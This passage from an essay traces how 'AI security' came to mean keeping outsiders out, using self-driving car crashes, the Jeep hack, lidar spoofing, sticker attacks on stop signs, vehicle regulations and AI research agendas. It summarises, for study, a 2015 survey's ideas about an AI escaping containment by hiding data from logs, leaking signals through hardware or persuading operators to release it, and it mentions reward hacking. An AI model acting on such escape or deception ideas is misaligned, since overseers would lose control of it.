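| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
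| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The changes of label were just as harmful, because each one made the software discard its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road with the traffic.

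At 3.9 seconds the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact, which was plenty of room. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration *a* of 7 metres per second squared, and allowed the deceleration to build up by no more than *j* = 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took *t* = *a*/*j* = 1.4 seconds to reach, and from a speed *v* the car needed a distance of

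*d* = *vt* − *jt*³/6 + (*v* − *jt*²/2)² / (2*a*)

At 44.8 mph (20 metres per second), this comes to about 42 metres. If the car had predicted her path correctly, it could have stopped within its own limits with some 30 metres to spare.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. Even after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

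That left the operator to prevent the crash. She had spent 34 per cent of the drive looking down towards her phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. When researchers fooled Tesla's and Mobileye's products, the companies answered that an attentive driver would correct the mistake. The Uber case weakens that answer, because this operator was distracted even though watching the road was her job.

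The car in Tempe hit the woman even though its lidar kept detecting her, whereas the attackers in the lidar experiments of Sato and colleagues had to hide a pedestrian from the recognition software.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

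Cruise (2024) submitted two reports on the accident to a California regulator. Cruise had commissioned both, so neither is an official finding. In one, the engineering consultancy Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

The robotaxi tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan hit her, then began to lose track of her. Just before the second impact, the lidar sensors that help the car locate a collision detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly located her at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision its software made it pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so it drove on to find a place to stop.

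A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped because it detected its wheels turning unevenly. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Three months earlier, a cone on the bonnet had kept Cruise's cars from moving.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees with Exponent about the first impact. Exponent's summary says that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman reads Exponent's own data as showing that it could have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second). Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of

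*v*² / (2*d*) ≈ 5.2 metres per second squared

or about 6.9 if the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond. A car can brake that hard on a dry road, so Koopman seems right about what was physically possible. But the software would have had to recognise the danger the instant she landed. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards without checking.

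Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, the car might try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

### How far to trust missing reports

The Cruise accident also shows how slowly facts can emerge, even when there are cameras and witnesses. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote the second report in the filing, found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play a video of it without describing what happened. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. The law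 firm did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone, although its clients were Cruise and General Motors and it did not interview the regulators. A company could much more easily keep quiet about an attack recorded only in its own logs.

Many cars may have no useful log. The Jeep takeover left almost no forensic evidence, and Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, has warned that hackers could already be causing accidents without the authorities noticing, because nobody looks for the evidence, according to NYU's *Hackers could take control of cars and kill millions, ministers warned*. This is possible, but his warning is not evidence that it is happening. Robotaxis record far more, as both investigations show, but a check for sensor failures could still miss a spoofed lidar, because the sensor would be working normally.

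A simple calculation shows how much the silence is worth. Suppose that *N* attacks have taken place, and that each has an independent chance *r* of being recognised and made public. Then

chance that the public hears of none = (1 − *r*)ᴺ

If one attack in ten becomes public, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of 29 attacks would. If only one in a hundred does, the same chance applies to almost 300 attacks.

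Nobody knows *r*, but it must vary greatly between kinds of attack. People notice when their car is missing or their vacuum cleaner swears at them, and cars that fail across a whole country make the news. But if a car misses a stop sign because of a sticker, the police may well blame the driver. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has taken over thousands of moving cars at once, but weak evidence that no attack has ever caused a crash.

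Uber's records show that, before the death in Tempe, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle ran into the test car. In two, passing pedestrians vandalised the car. The NTSB describes no hacking or sensor attack among the rest, though an attack would be listed only if somebody had recognised it.

A lack of motive probably explains much of the absence of recorded cases. The car thieves wanted a car, the activists wanted publicity, and the people who hijacked the vacuum cleaners apparently wanted to upset the owners, so none of them needed to cause a crash. Attackers can also do great damage to a carmaker without tampering with its cars. The CyberWire (2026) reported that after a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025, the company's wholesale volumes for the last quarter of the year were 43.3 per cent lower than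 a year earlier.

But motives can change much faster than the cars on the road. In a 2026 survey that McManus cites, 83 per cent of automotive software developers thought vehicles would likely be significant targets for hackers within three years. The developers may be wrong, but the lack of recorded attacks in years when few people had a reason to attack is weak evidence against their forecast.

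## What regulators and AI research agendas wrote before and after the episodes

The attacks of 2015 to 2017 could have created the idea that AI security means keeping outsiders out, supplied examples for people who already held that idea, or changed funding and rules. The first possibility is the easiest to check, because the attacks could not have created the idea if people were already writing about it before they happened.

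### The draft of January 2015

The draft research priorities by Russell and colleagues, dated 23 January 2015, defined security as preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties. That definition cannot have come from Greenberg's drive in the Jeep six months later, Petit's presentation on lidar ten months later, or the first road-sign stickers two and a half years later.

The draft's examples came from ordinary computing. Russell and colleagues expected AI systems to make up a growing share of cyberattack targets, and expected attackers to use AI too. They named Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two flaws in common server software that made headlines in 2014, as examples of what better engineering could prevent. Heartbleed let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords, and the Bash bug let them run commands. They suggested one remedy was SAFE, a DARPA programme to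 build hardware and software together so that the machine enforces security rules. They added that no such programme could remove every flaw, because a proof about software holds only if its assumptions are true.

The draft mentions self-driving cars repeatedly, but not in its passages on security. Russell and colleagues asked who would be liable if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads and their makers were sued over the other half. They also asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. They wanted formal proofs of the car's software where possible, and research on how it should hand control back to a person.

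By January 2015, the two university studies of car hacking from 2010 and 2011 were well known among security researchers, and Miller and Valasek had published their work on the Ford and the Toyota. Russell and colleagues either did not know this work or did not think of it as AI security.

Car hacking may have influenced the January draft indirectly. Under verification, the draft cited another DARPA programme, HACMS, which used mathematical proofs to produce software without exploitable errors. Kathleen Fisher, who had set up HACMS, presented it in 2014 as a way to make vehicles more secure, after researchers and hackers had shown they could attack networked machines from a distance. Any influence probably came from the older experiments, which supplied a reason to prove software correct.

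### What changed before publication

*AI Magazine* gives 31 December 2015 as the publication date of the article by Russell and colleagues. By then, Fiat Chrysler had announced its recall and Petit's team had presented its false-wall attack. Yet the article's passages on security match the draft almost word for word, with minor edits to the names of the Heartbleed and Bash bugs and to a cross-reference, and neither version of those passages mentions vehicles.

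Russell and colleagues did revise other parts of the text at some point during the year. They added a question about whether autonomous weapons would become the favoured tool of oppressors or terrorists, and another about keeping specific people responsible for what such weapons do. They also cut a sentence on statistical methods. They left the security passages unchanged, but they may have finished revising before July, too early to include the Jeep attack. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence of what they thought of it.

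In the long-term passage on security, also unchanged since January, Russell and colleagues suggested that if nobody could guarantee the behaviour of a very capable AI system, it might be useful to build a "container" for it. Security researchers would then have to defend against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a companion document from about the same time as the draft, develops this much further. It offers ideas for people who might apply for research grants. Its short-term passage on security is headed "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", which is narrower than the definition. But the long-term part is almost entirely about stopping an AI system from escaping.

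Some of the questions concern software, such as whether an AI inside a virtual machine could hide information from its own log files by inserting control characters, and whether testers could find holes in the virtualisation software before the AI did. Others concern hardware, because a computer with no network connection might still send signals through radio waves, vibrations or small changes in its power consumption. The contributors also asked how to dispose of the machine safely afterwards.

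They also considered that an AI might persuade an operator to release it, so they proposed training operators to resist manipulation and requiring two people to authorise critical decisions. They suggested learning from the precautions against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In January 2015, some of the people who defined AI security in terms of unauthorised outsiders also used the word "security" for the opposite problem of an AI system trying to break out.

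### Adversarial examples before the stickers

The sticker experiments depended on a weakness that AI researchers had known about since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* cites their paper in its discussion of control rather than security. It asks what new risks this instability could create in systems that learn by trial and error, and suggests that such a system should need at least two distinct views of a situation before deciding what it is. Researchers later proposed a similar safeguard for cars, in which sensors are checked against each other.

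*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper on accidents in machine learning, treats the weakness similarly. It appeared in June 2016, almost a year after the Jeep attack, and discusses adversarial examples mainly as a cause of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

Suppose a cleaning robot learns a model *R̂* that scores how clean a room looks. The robot then searches for the action *a* that gives the highest score,

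*a\** = argmax *R̂*(*s*(*a*))

where *s*(*a*) is the room after the action. A person attacking a sign classifier searches for the altered picture with the highest loss,

*x′* = argmax *J*(*f*(*x′*), *y*)

among the changes that the attacker can make. In both cases a search finds inputs on which a learned model is badly wrong. The robot may find an arrangement of the room that the model scores as spotless although it is filthy. Nobody has attacked it. The search that an outsider carries out against a stop sign is part of the robot's normal operation.

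The paper covers security in one line of a list of related topics, alongside privacy, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy. A footnote explains that security concerns attacks on a legitimate machine-learning system, such as a criminal trying to fool face recognition, while abuse means using a machine-learning system to carry out attacks, such as training it to break into websites.

The paper cites six works on security, which cover subjects such as corrupted training data and images that fool neural networks. It cites nothing on the Jeep, the lidar experiments or any other attack on a vehicle. The oldest of the six is "The security of machine learning", an article from 2010. Researchers had been studying attacks on learning systems, such as spam filters, for years before anyone spoofed a car's lidar.

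The missing references prove little by themselves, because the paper was about accidents and mentioned security only to say that others were working on it. But it could naturally have mentioned the Jeep attack where it described researchers who study the safety and security of machines that interact with the physical world. The example it gave there was the mathematical verification of the system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

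### Cars in later texts on AI

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study of AI has a similar history to the research priorities. It grew out of a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California. Russell and colleagues quote its founding document on the danger of losing control of very capable systems, a concern that did not come from car hacking.

In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI, which recommended that government agencies plan for how AI and cybersecurity would affect each other. This is a broad statement of concern about outside attackers, based on computer security in general.

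The introduction to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, lists "protecting vehicle cyber-security" among the challenges that self-driving technology will bring, along with rebuilding infrastructure and adapting laws. Two years after the Jeep attack, hacked cars were familiar enough to mention without explanation. But the phrase concerns a consequence of self-driving cars and doesn't define AI security.

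In *Life 3.0*, published the same year, Tegmark imagined an enemy crippling a country's economy by hacking and crashing self-driving cars, aircraft, power grids and industrial robots. By early 2018, researchers surveying malicious uses of AI also expected new attacks that would make autonomous vehicles crash. They classed these attacks as threats to physical security and adversarial examples as threats to digital security, though a stickered stop sign fits both categories because it is an adversarial example that could cause a crash.

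The stop sign eventually became a standard example. When the US standards agency, NIST, published a guide to attacks on machine learning in January 2024, it illustrated one type of attack for the public with markings that make a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The guide itself describes the stickers used by Eykholt's group and an earlier experiment in which printed spectacle frames misled face recognition, so NIST would have had an example of a physical attack even without the stickers.

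This is the clearest influence of the episodes on general writing about AI security. They gave it an image that is easy to understand but somewhat misleading, since the original stickers did not fool the detectors that cars need, and published attacks mostly failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Who paid for the research

The first large sum for this kind of AI research also came too early for the attacks to have prompted it. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. Two of the main organisations then working on the subject, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk announced the donation in January 2015, and the Future of Life Institute named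 the first recipients on 1 July, three weeks before *Wired* published Greenberg's article.

The funding and the definition were closely connected. The Future of Life Institute's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial AI* (2016) presents the priorities as a summary of the areas the institute's grants covered. One grant supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A researcher funded by this programme could therefore study accidents and treat outside attackers as a neighbouring subject.

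Money for defences against adversarial examples came later, from DARPA, which in 2019 announced a programme called GARD to protect learned models from deception. The sticker research may have helped to justify the programme, but so may hundreds of other papers on adversarial examples, most of which had nothing to do with roads.

### From the Jeep to binding rules

The Jeep episode had a much more direct effect on vehicle security, where it led to a change of threat model in an official text. On 24 July 2015, three days after Greenberg's article appeared, the CERT Coordination Center published a warning in response. The center advised manufacturers to plan for skilled and possibly well-funded attackers who gain access over a network, and to isolate safety-critical systems from those that handle entertainment, diagnostics and remote communication. It said software updates were necessary but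 not sufficient.

On the day the article came out, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal security standards for cars, so they must have drafted it earlier. Markey had begun questioning carmakers in December 2013, prompted by Miller and Valasek's experiments on the Ford and the Toyota, which the industry had dismissed. The bill did not become law.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, could treat the Jeep's flaw as an ordinary safety defect, so the recall needed no new law. In October 2016 the agency issued voluntary cybersecurity guidance, much of which matches the stages of the Jeep attack. It advises manufacturers to close unneeded network ports, restrict who can change a control unit's software, and keep critical networks separate from those with outside connections. NHTSA also suggested that diagnostic commands that disable the brakes should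 work only at low speed. The Jeep already had such a limit, which had protected Greenberg.

NHTSA's revised guidance of September 2022, which remained voluntary, added risks to sensors. It asked manufacturers to consider false satellite-navigation signals, altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, blinded cameras, and inputs that cause false detections by learned models. The list resembles the experiments carried out from 2015 onwards, so the research had clearly reached the regulator.

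Elsewhere the rules became compulsory. A United Nations task force began work on vehicle cybersecurity at the end of 2016, and UN Regulation 155 came into force in January 2021. Before a government approves a type of vehicle for sale, the manufacturer must show that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and must apply that system to the type. The European Union applied the regulation to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan there because adapting the old design would have cost too much. The United States does not take part in this approval system, so its rules remained much looser.

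An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including forged messages, doctored updates, sensor interference, and employees who abuse their access to a carmaker's servers.

It is hard to say how much of this the Jeep attack caused. Regulators would probably have had to act anyway, because cars were getting permanent internet connections and over-the-air updates. The attack at least made it difficult for manufacturers to argue that the danger was theoretical, and the timing is consistent with it having had some influence.

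### How the engineering standard rates an attack

Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a standard of August 2021, to do the work that Regulation 155 requires. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, work out possible routes, and rate both the harm and how feasible each route is. One formula among the standard's examples combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5:

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F*

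Here *I* is the impact, from 0 (negligible) to 2 (severe), and *F* is the feasibility, from 0 (very low) to 2 (high). In the simplest method, feasibility depends only on where the attacker has to be. An attack over a long-distance network is rated high, and one that requires physical access is rated very low.

Loss of control over a car's brakes counts as a severe impact. If the attacker gets in over the phone network, as Miller and Valasek did in 2015, the risk is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the maximum. If the attacker needs the diagnostic port, as Miller and Valasek did in 2016, the risk is 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, the minimum, because the formula still reflects the old objection about physical access.

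That zero can be misleading. The thieves who took Ian Tabor's car had to reach wiring behind its headlight, so the simplest method would also give their attack the lowest possible risk, however common such thefts became. The standard offers a more careful method, which considers the time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. A ready-made theft device greatly reduces the skill and time needed, so the rating should rise.

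A sticker on a road sign is also hard to handle with the simplest method because the attacker needs physical access only to the sign, which anyone can walk up to, and not to the car.

### A misread sign under three standards

Carmakers also have to prevent unintentional errors, which fall under other standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous because the design cannot handle some situation. It explicitly excludes cyberattacks, which other standards cover. A missed stop sign can therefore come under any of three standards, depending on the cause.

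| Why the car misses the stop sign | Standard | What engineers have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's electronics fail | ISO 26262 | How faults arise, and how the car detects them |
| Low sun or a branch makes the sign hard to recognise | ISO 21448 | Which conditions defeat a system that has no fault |
| Somebody adds stickers designed to fool the software | ISO/SAE 21434 | What an attacker could do, and how easily |

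Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. They try to make the known dangerous ones safe, and to do enough test driving and simulation to find the unknown ones. The standard addresses cases like that of Uber's test car in Tempe, which reported no sensor failures.

The division according to intent can look arbitrary, because the same black and white marks could come from a vandal who was not thinking about cars at all. But there is a mathematical reason for it. Let *x* be a possible state of the sign, including the light and any marks on it, and let *H*(*x*) be the harm the car can be expected to cause when it encounters that state. If nobody is attacking, each state occurs with some probability *P*(*x*), and the expected harm is

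Σ *P*(*x*) *H*(*x*)

An attacker who can produce any state in a set *A* will choose the worst one, so the expected harm becomes

max *H*(*x*), for *x* in *A*

A pattern that would appear by accident on one sign in a billion adds almost nothing to the sum, but it may determine the maximum if it lies in *A*. So a carmaker can drive millions of miles to estimate the sum and learn hardly anything about the maximum.

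In practice, work on accidents and work on attacks overlap. A detector that recognises signs under dirt, shadows and graffiti should be harder to fool with stickers, and a map or second sensor may remedy both problems. The car usually cannot determine why a sign looks odd, so the engineers who handle accidents and those who handle attacks have to agree on what the car should do.

### Cars from China and Russia

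In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce published a rule banning the import and sale of passenger cars with certain software or hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban covers software for automated driving and both software and hardware for communicating with the outside world. The department argued that such suppliers could collect data on drivers or manipulate cars remotely.

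The rule's ban on software applies from model year 2027, and cars of that model year began to go on sale in 2026. Its ban on hardware applies from model year 2030.

The feared result is close to what Miller and Valasek demonstrated, but a supplier would not need their months of work. It writes the software and holds the keys for signing updates, so the car would accept its new code as genuine even with the signature check that might have stopped the Jeep attack. The legal basis for the rule was a 2019 executive order on foreign suppliers of communications technology in general, so the rule came from rivalry between states at least as much as from research on cars.

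### "AI security" in 2025 and 2026

"AI security" now has several official meanings. The one in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is close to the definition that Russell and colleagues used. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses and change how they work, and it lists adversarial examples and corrupted training data among the methods of attack. This part of the Act mostly doesn't apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules.

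NIST updated its guide to attacks on machine learning in March 2025. For models that classify or predict, the guide distinguishes attacks that fool the finished model, attacks that corrupt its training, and attacks that extract private information. For models that generate text or images, it adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's restrictions on the model. The attacker may then be a paying customer with every right to use the system, rather than a stranger breaking in.

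The British government moved further from the older meaning in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. Most of these cases involve using an AI system to attack other people, not attacking the system itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called such use abuse and explicitly distinguished it from security.

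The American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Its tasks include looking for hidden weaknesses and deliberate back doors in AI systems from rival countries. The suspected attacker is the system's maker, as in the rule on connected cars.

Researchers use the term just as broadly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on "AI reliability and security". The areas range from keeping AI systems under human control to preventing the theft of models and protecting the computers on which they run. Of 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area. They scored importance and tractability from 1 to 5, and the survey ranks the areas by the product of the two averages:

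| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

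The order could easily have been different, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third place. O'Brien and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication.

Still, the top five mostly concern what a model can do, what people might do with it, and whether it might deceive them, and have little to do with outsiders who tamper with an AI system. Work on keeping intruders out appears in another group, of eight areas that the experts considered very important but too hard to advance much with $10 million over two years. This work includes access control, secure supply chains and protection of the keys that guard a model's data.

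The survey's definition of importance may also have made attacks on single vehicles seem less important. The survey asked whether solving a problem would significantly reduce the risk of harm exceeding 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. One altered stop sign is very unlikely to cause that much harm, though a takeover of hundreds of thousands of cars at once could.

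## How well the outside-attacker picture fits the cases

People who think of AI security as keeping intruders out usually assume that an attacker is outside the system, crosses a boundary to get in, intends harm, and has no authorisation. Russell and colleagues mention the intent and the lack of authorisation in their definition of security. The outsider and the boundary come from the everyday idea of a break-in.

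### The four assumptions

The table applies the assumptions to the attacker each group of researchers imitated. The researchers themselves meant no harm, and Miller and Valasek owned the Jeep they attacked.

| Attack | Someone outside | A boundary they cross | A harmful intention | No authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep takeover | Yes, possibly in another city | Yes, from the phone network into the head unit and on to the control units | Yes | Yes |
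| Lidar spoofing | Yes, at the roadside or in another vehicle | No, the sensor accepts light from anywhere | Yes, but stray light and reflections can have similar effects | Unclear, because a lidar has no list of permitted light sources |
| Altered stop sign | Yes, someone who never touches the car | No, the camera records the sign as it is | Yes, but ordinary graffiti might do the same | Unclear, because the attacker may not alter the sign but does nothing to the car |

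The Jeep attack fits all four. Although the attacker entered through the head unit's messaging service, which required no password, they then replaced the software on a second chip, which only Fiat Chrysler and its suppliers had any right to do.

A lidar has to let in light from outside to work. Petit and colleagues expected a fully automated vehicle to rely "unconditionally" on its sensors, and in such a vehicle the attacker's light has no boundary to break through. Some later defences create one. Pulse fingerprinting works a little like a password, and the attackers who fired rapid pulses were in effect guessing it. Mirrors get around this defence because they return the lidar's own light.

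An attacker who uses a sticker stays even farther away. Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker who might have no control over a vehicle's systems but could change the objects the vehicle relied on. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said of such attacks, "You're not doing it by breaking into the system," in *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*, an article reposted by Stanford CIS.

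### Whether tricking a car is hacking

Lawyers need a more exact answer, because American law punishes people who damage computers without authorisation. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, to an altered stop sign. Three of the five people who wrote the paper had worked on the sticker experiments.

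In one imagined scenario, an engineer at a driverless-car company finds a way to alter a stop sign so that a car speeds up. Her boss takes the company's own cars off the road, then defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

A prosecutor could argue that the boss had transmitted "information" to the car's computer through the sign, and had caused damage without authorisation. Courts have read the law broadly when public safety was at stake. In one case a man jammed a police dispatch centre's radio, and the court treated his signal as a transmission. That precedent seems to fit a laser aimed at a lidar better than a sticker, because a laser pulse is also a signal someone sends.

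The defence could argue that the boss had not circumvented any security measure. A court declined to apply the act to a man who won money from an electronic poker machine by pressing its buttons in an order that exposed a flaw. The machine was a protected computer, but he had used only its buttons. Calo and colleagues conclude that the law is unclear about the stop sign. The act would almost certainly apply if the boss had caused the same crash by exploiting a flaw to get into the car and changing its software.

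Both answers to whether altering a road sign is hacking have awkward consequences. If it is, then wearing make-up that stops an airport camera from recognising you might be hacking too. If it isn't, companies may have less reason to make their machines hard to trick. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with poor security, could also act against those whose products are too easy to trick, without deciding that tricking is hacking. This seems sensible, because a carmaker's duty to prepare for altered signs need not depend on which crime the person who altered them committed.

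### Environments in which the assumptions fail

Russell and colleagues offer a description that fits the three attacks better than a break-in does, though they did not write it with these attacks in mind. A mathematical proof about a machine's behaviour, they write, has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions *φ*, then the behaviour satisfies requirements *ψ*

For a lidar, *φ* might be that all the light arriving during the listening time is a direct echo of its own pulse, and *ψ* might be that the car brakes only for real obstacles. For a sign classifier, *φ* might be that stop signs look like the ones in its training pictures. For the Jeep, *φ* might be that every message on the bus comes from one of the car's own properly working control units.

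In all three cases the attacker picks an environment in which *φ* is false. A proof that assumes *φ* would remain correct, but it would no longer apply to the car. This description does not require a boundary, and it also covers unintended failures, since another car's lidar, a wet road or a branch in front of a sign can make *φ* false. The abstract of Petit's 2015 Black Hat Europe talk, *Self-Driving and Connected Cars*, states that sensors have to withstand "intentional or unintentional attacks", a phrase that contradicts itself if security is defined by intention.

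Ordinary graffiti is the obvious candidate for an unintentional attack on a sign classifier. Eykholt and colleagues printed a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign next to their own altered sign, to show how similar they looked. But they compared their altered signs only with clean ones, so the experiment didn't measure how often ordinary graffiti would cause the same errors. It would probably do so much less often, because the researchers had to search for patterns that worked from many distances and angles. Even without graffiti, one of the two classifiers mislabelled 9 per cent of its ordinary test pictures.

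The Jeep attack could not have happened by accident. A faulty control unit may send wrong messages, but someone had to write new software for a chip and use it to disable the transmission.

Russell and colleagues discuss false assumptions under validity, not under security. A stop sign altered with stickers therefore belongs under both headings. It is a security problem because someone altered the sign on purpose, and a validity problem because the designers made a false assumption about stop signs.

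### Average error and worst error

Cars have separate standards for accidents and attacks, and the two also call for different measures of performance, an average over natural conditions for accidents and the worst case for attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines both measures for image classifiers. The average case is the share of pictures a classifier gets right under the kinds of blur, noise and bad weather that commonly affect cameras. The worst case is the share it gets right under the most damaging small change.

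An example from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a system fails in one case out of a billion, and that engineers test it on a million random cases. The chance that they find a failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent

So they will almost certainly report a perfect score, but an attacker who works out what triggers the failure can cause it every time.

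Average and worst errors are not independent, however. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that they have the same underlying cause. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size that the sticker classifiers used, consists of 3,072 numbers. Add random noise with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.1 to each number, and the noisy picture will typically lie at a distance of *σ*√3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. Suppose that the classifier gets 1 per cent of these noisy pictures wrong, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The nearest wrong answer is then at a distance of

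*d* = −*σ*Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23

where Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33 is the point below which 1 per cent of a standard normal distribution lies. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy picture. Noise spreads its changes over all 3,072 directions, and hardly any of them lead towards the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does.

Ford and colleagues measured several neural networks and found errors at roughly the distances the formula predicts, even though the boundary in a neural network is not flat. Their result concerns faint changes to a whole picture, so it may not hold for bold stickers on part of a sign. Where it does hold, attackers exploit a weakness that bad conditions also expose by chance.

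If so, a remedy for one kind of error should help with the other. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) tested this with adversarial training, in which a model practises on pictures altered to fool it. The training improved results for every broad type of corruption, such as noise and weather. But it worsened results for two particular corruptions, contrast changes and fog, which a car encounters far more often than an attack.

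### The objection that an attacker could remove the sign

Worst-case error matters for security only if attackers would bother to cause it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues doubted that they would. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped show that printed adversarial pictures could fool a classifier.

The paper considers an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. The attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Stickers meant to fool a car's software take skill and effort, and may not work on the software in a particular car. Knocking the sign over works against every model, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The paper includes a photograph of a real stop sign that had been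 knocked down.

Gilmer and colleagues examined other popular examples in the same way. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could design a number plate that software misreads, but a person checking the photograph would read it correctly. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would be simpler and would stop the person from reading it too. The researchers looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with an imperceptible change, and found none.

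Later evidence mostly supports them. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of sticker and function on commercial cars, and 28 failed. The activists who stopped robotaxis in San Francisco used traffic cones.

Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that signs blow over in the wind, that some junctions are missing a sign, and that people wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A self-driving car has to be safe in all these situations. If it is safe when a stop sign is missing, a sticker that hides the sign adds little danger.

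The objection that an attacker could simply knock a sign over is hard to answer when stickers hide the sign from a car, but easier when an attacker creates a false sign or changes a number. Knocking a sign over will not make a car speed up towards 85 miles per hour, as McAfee's strip of tape did. An attacker could put up a counterfeit 85 mph sign, but other drivers would probably notice it sooner than two inches of tape.

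#### Stickers can pass unnoticed

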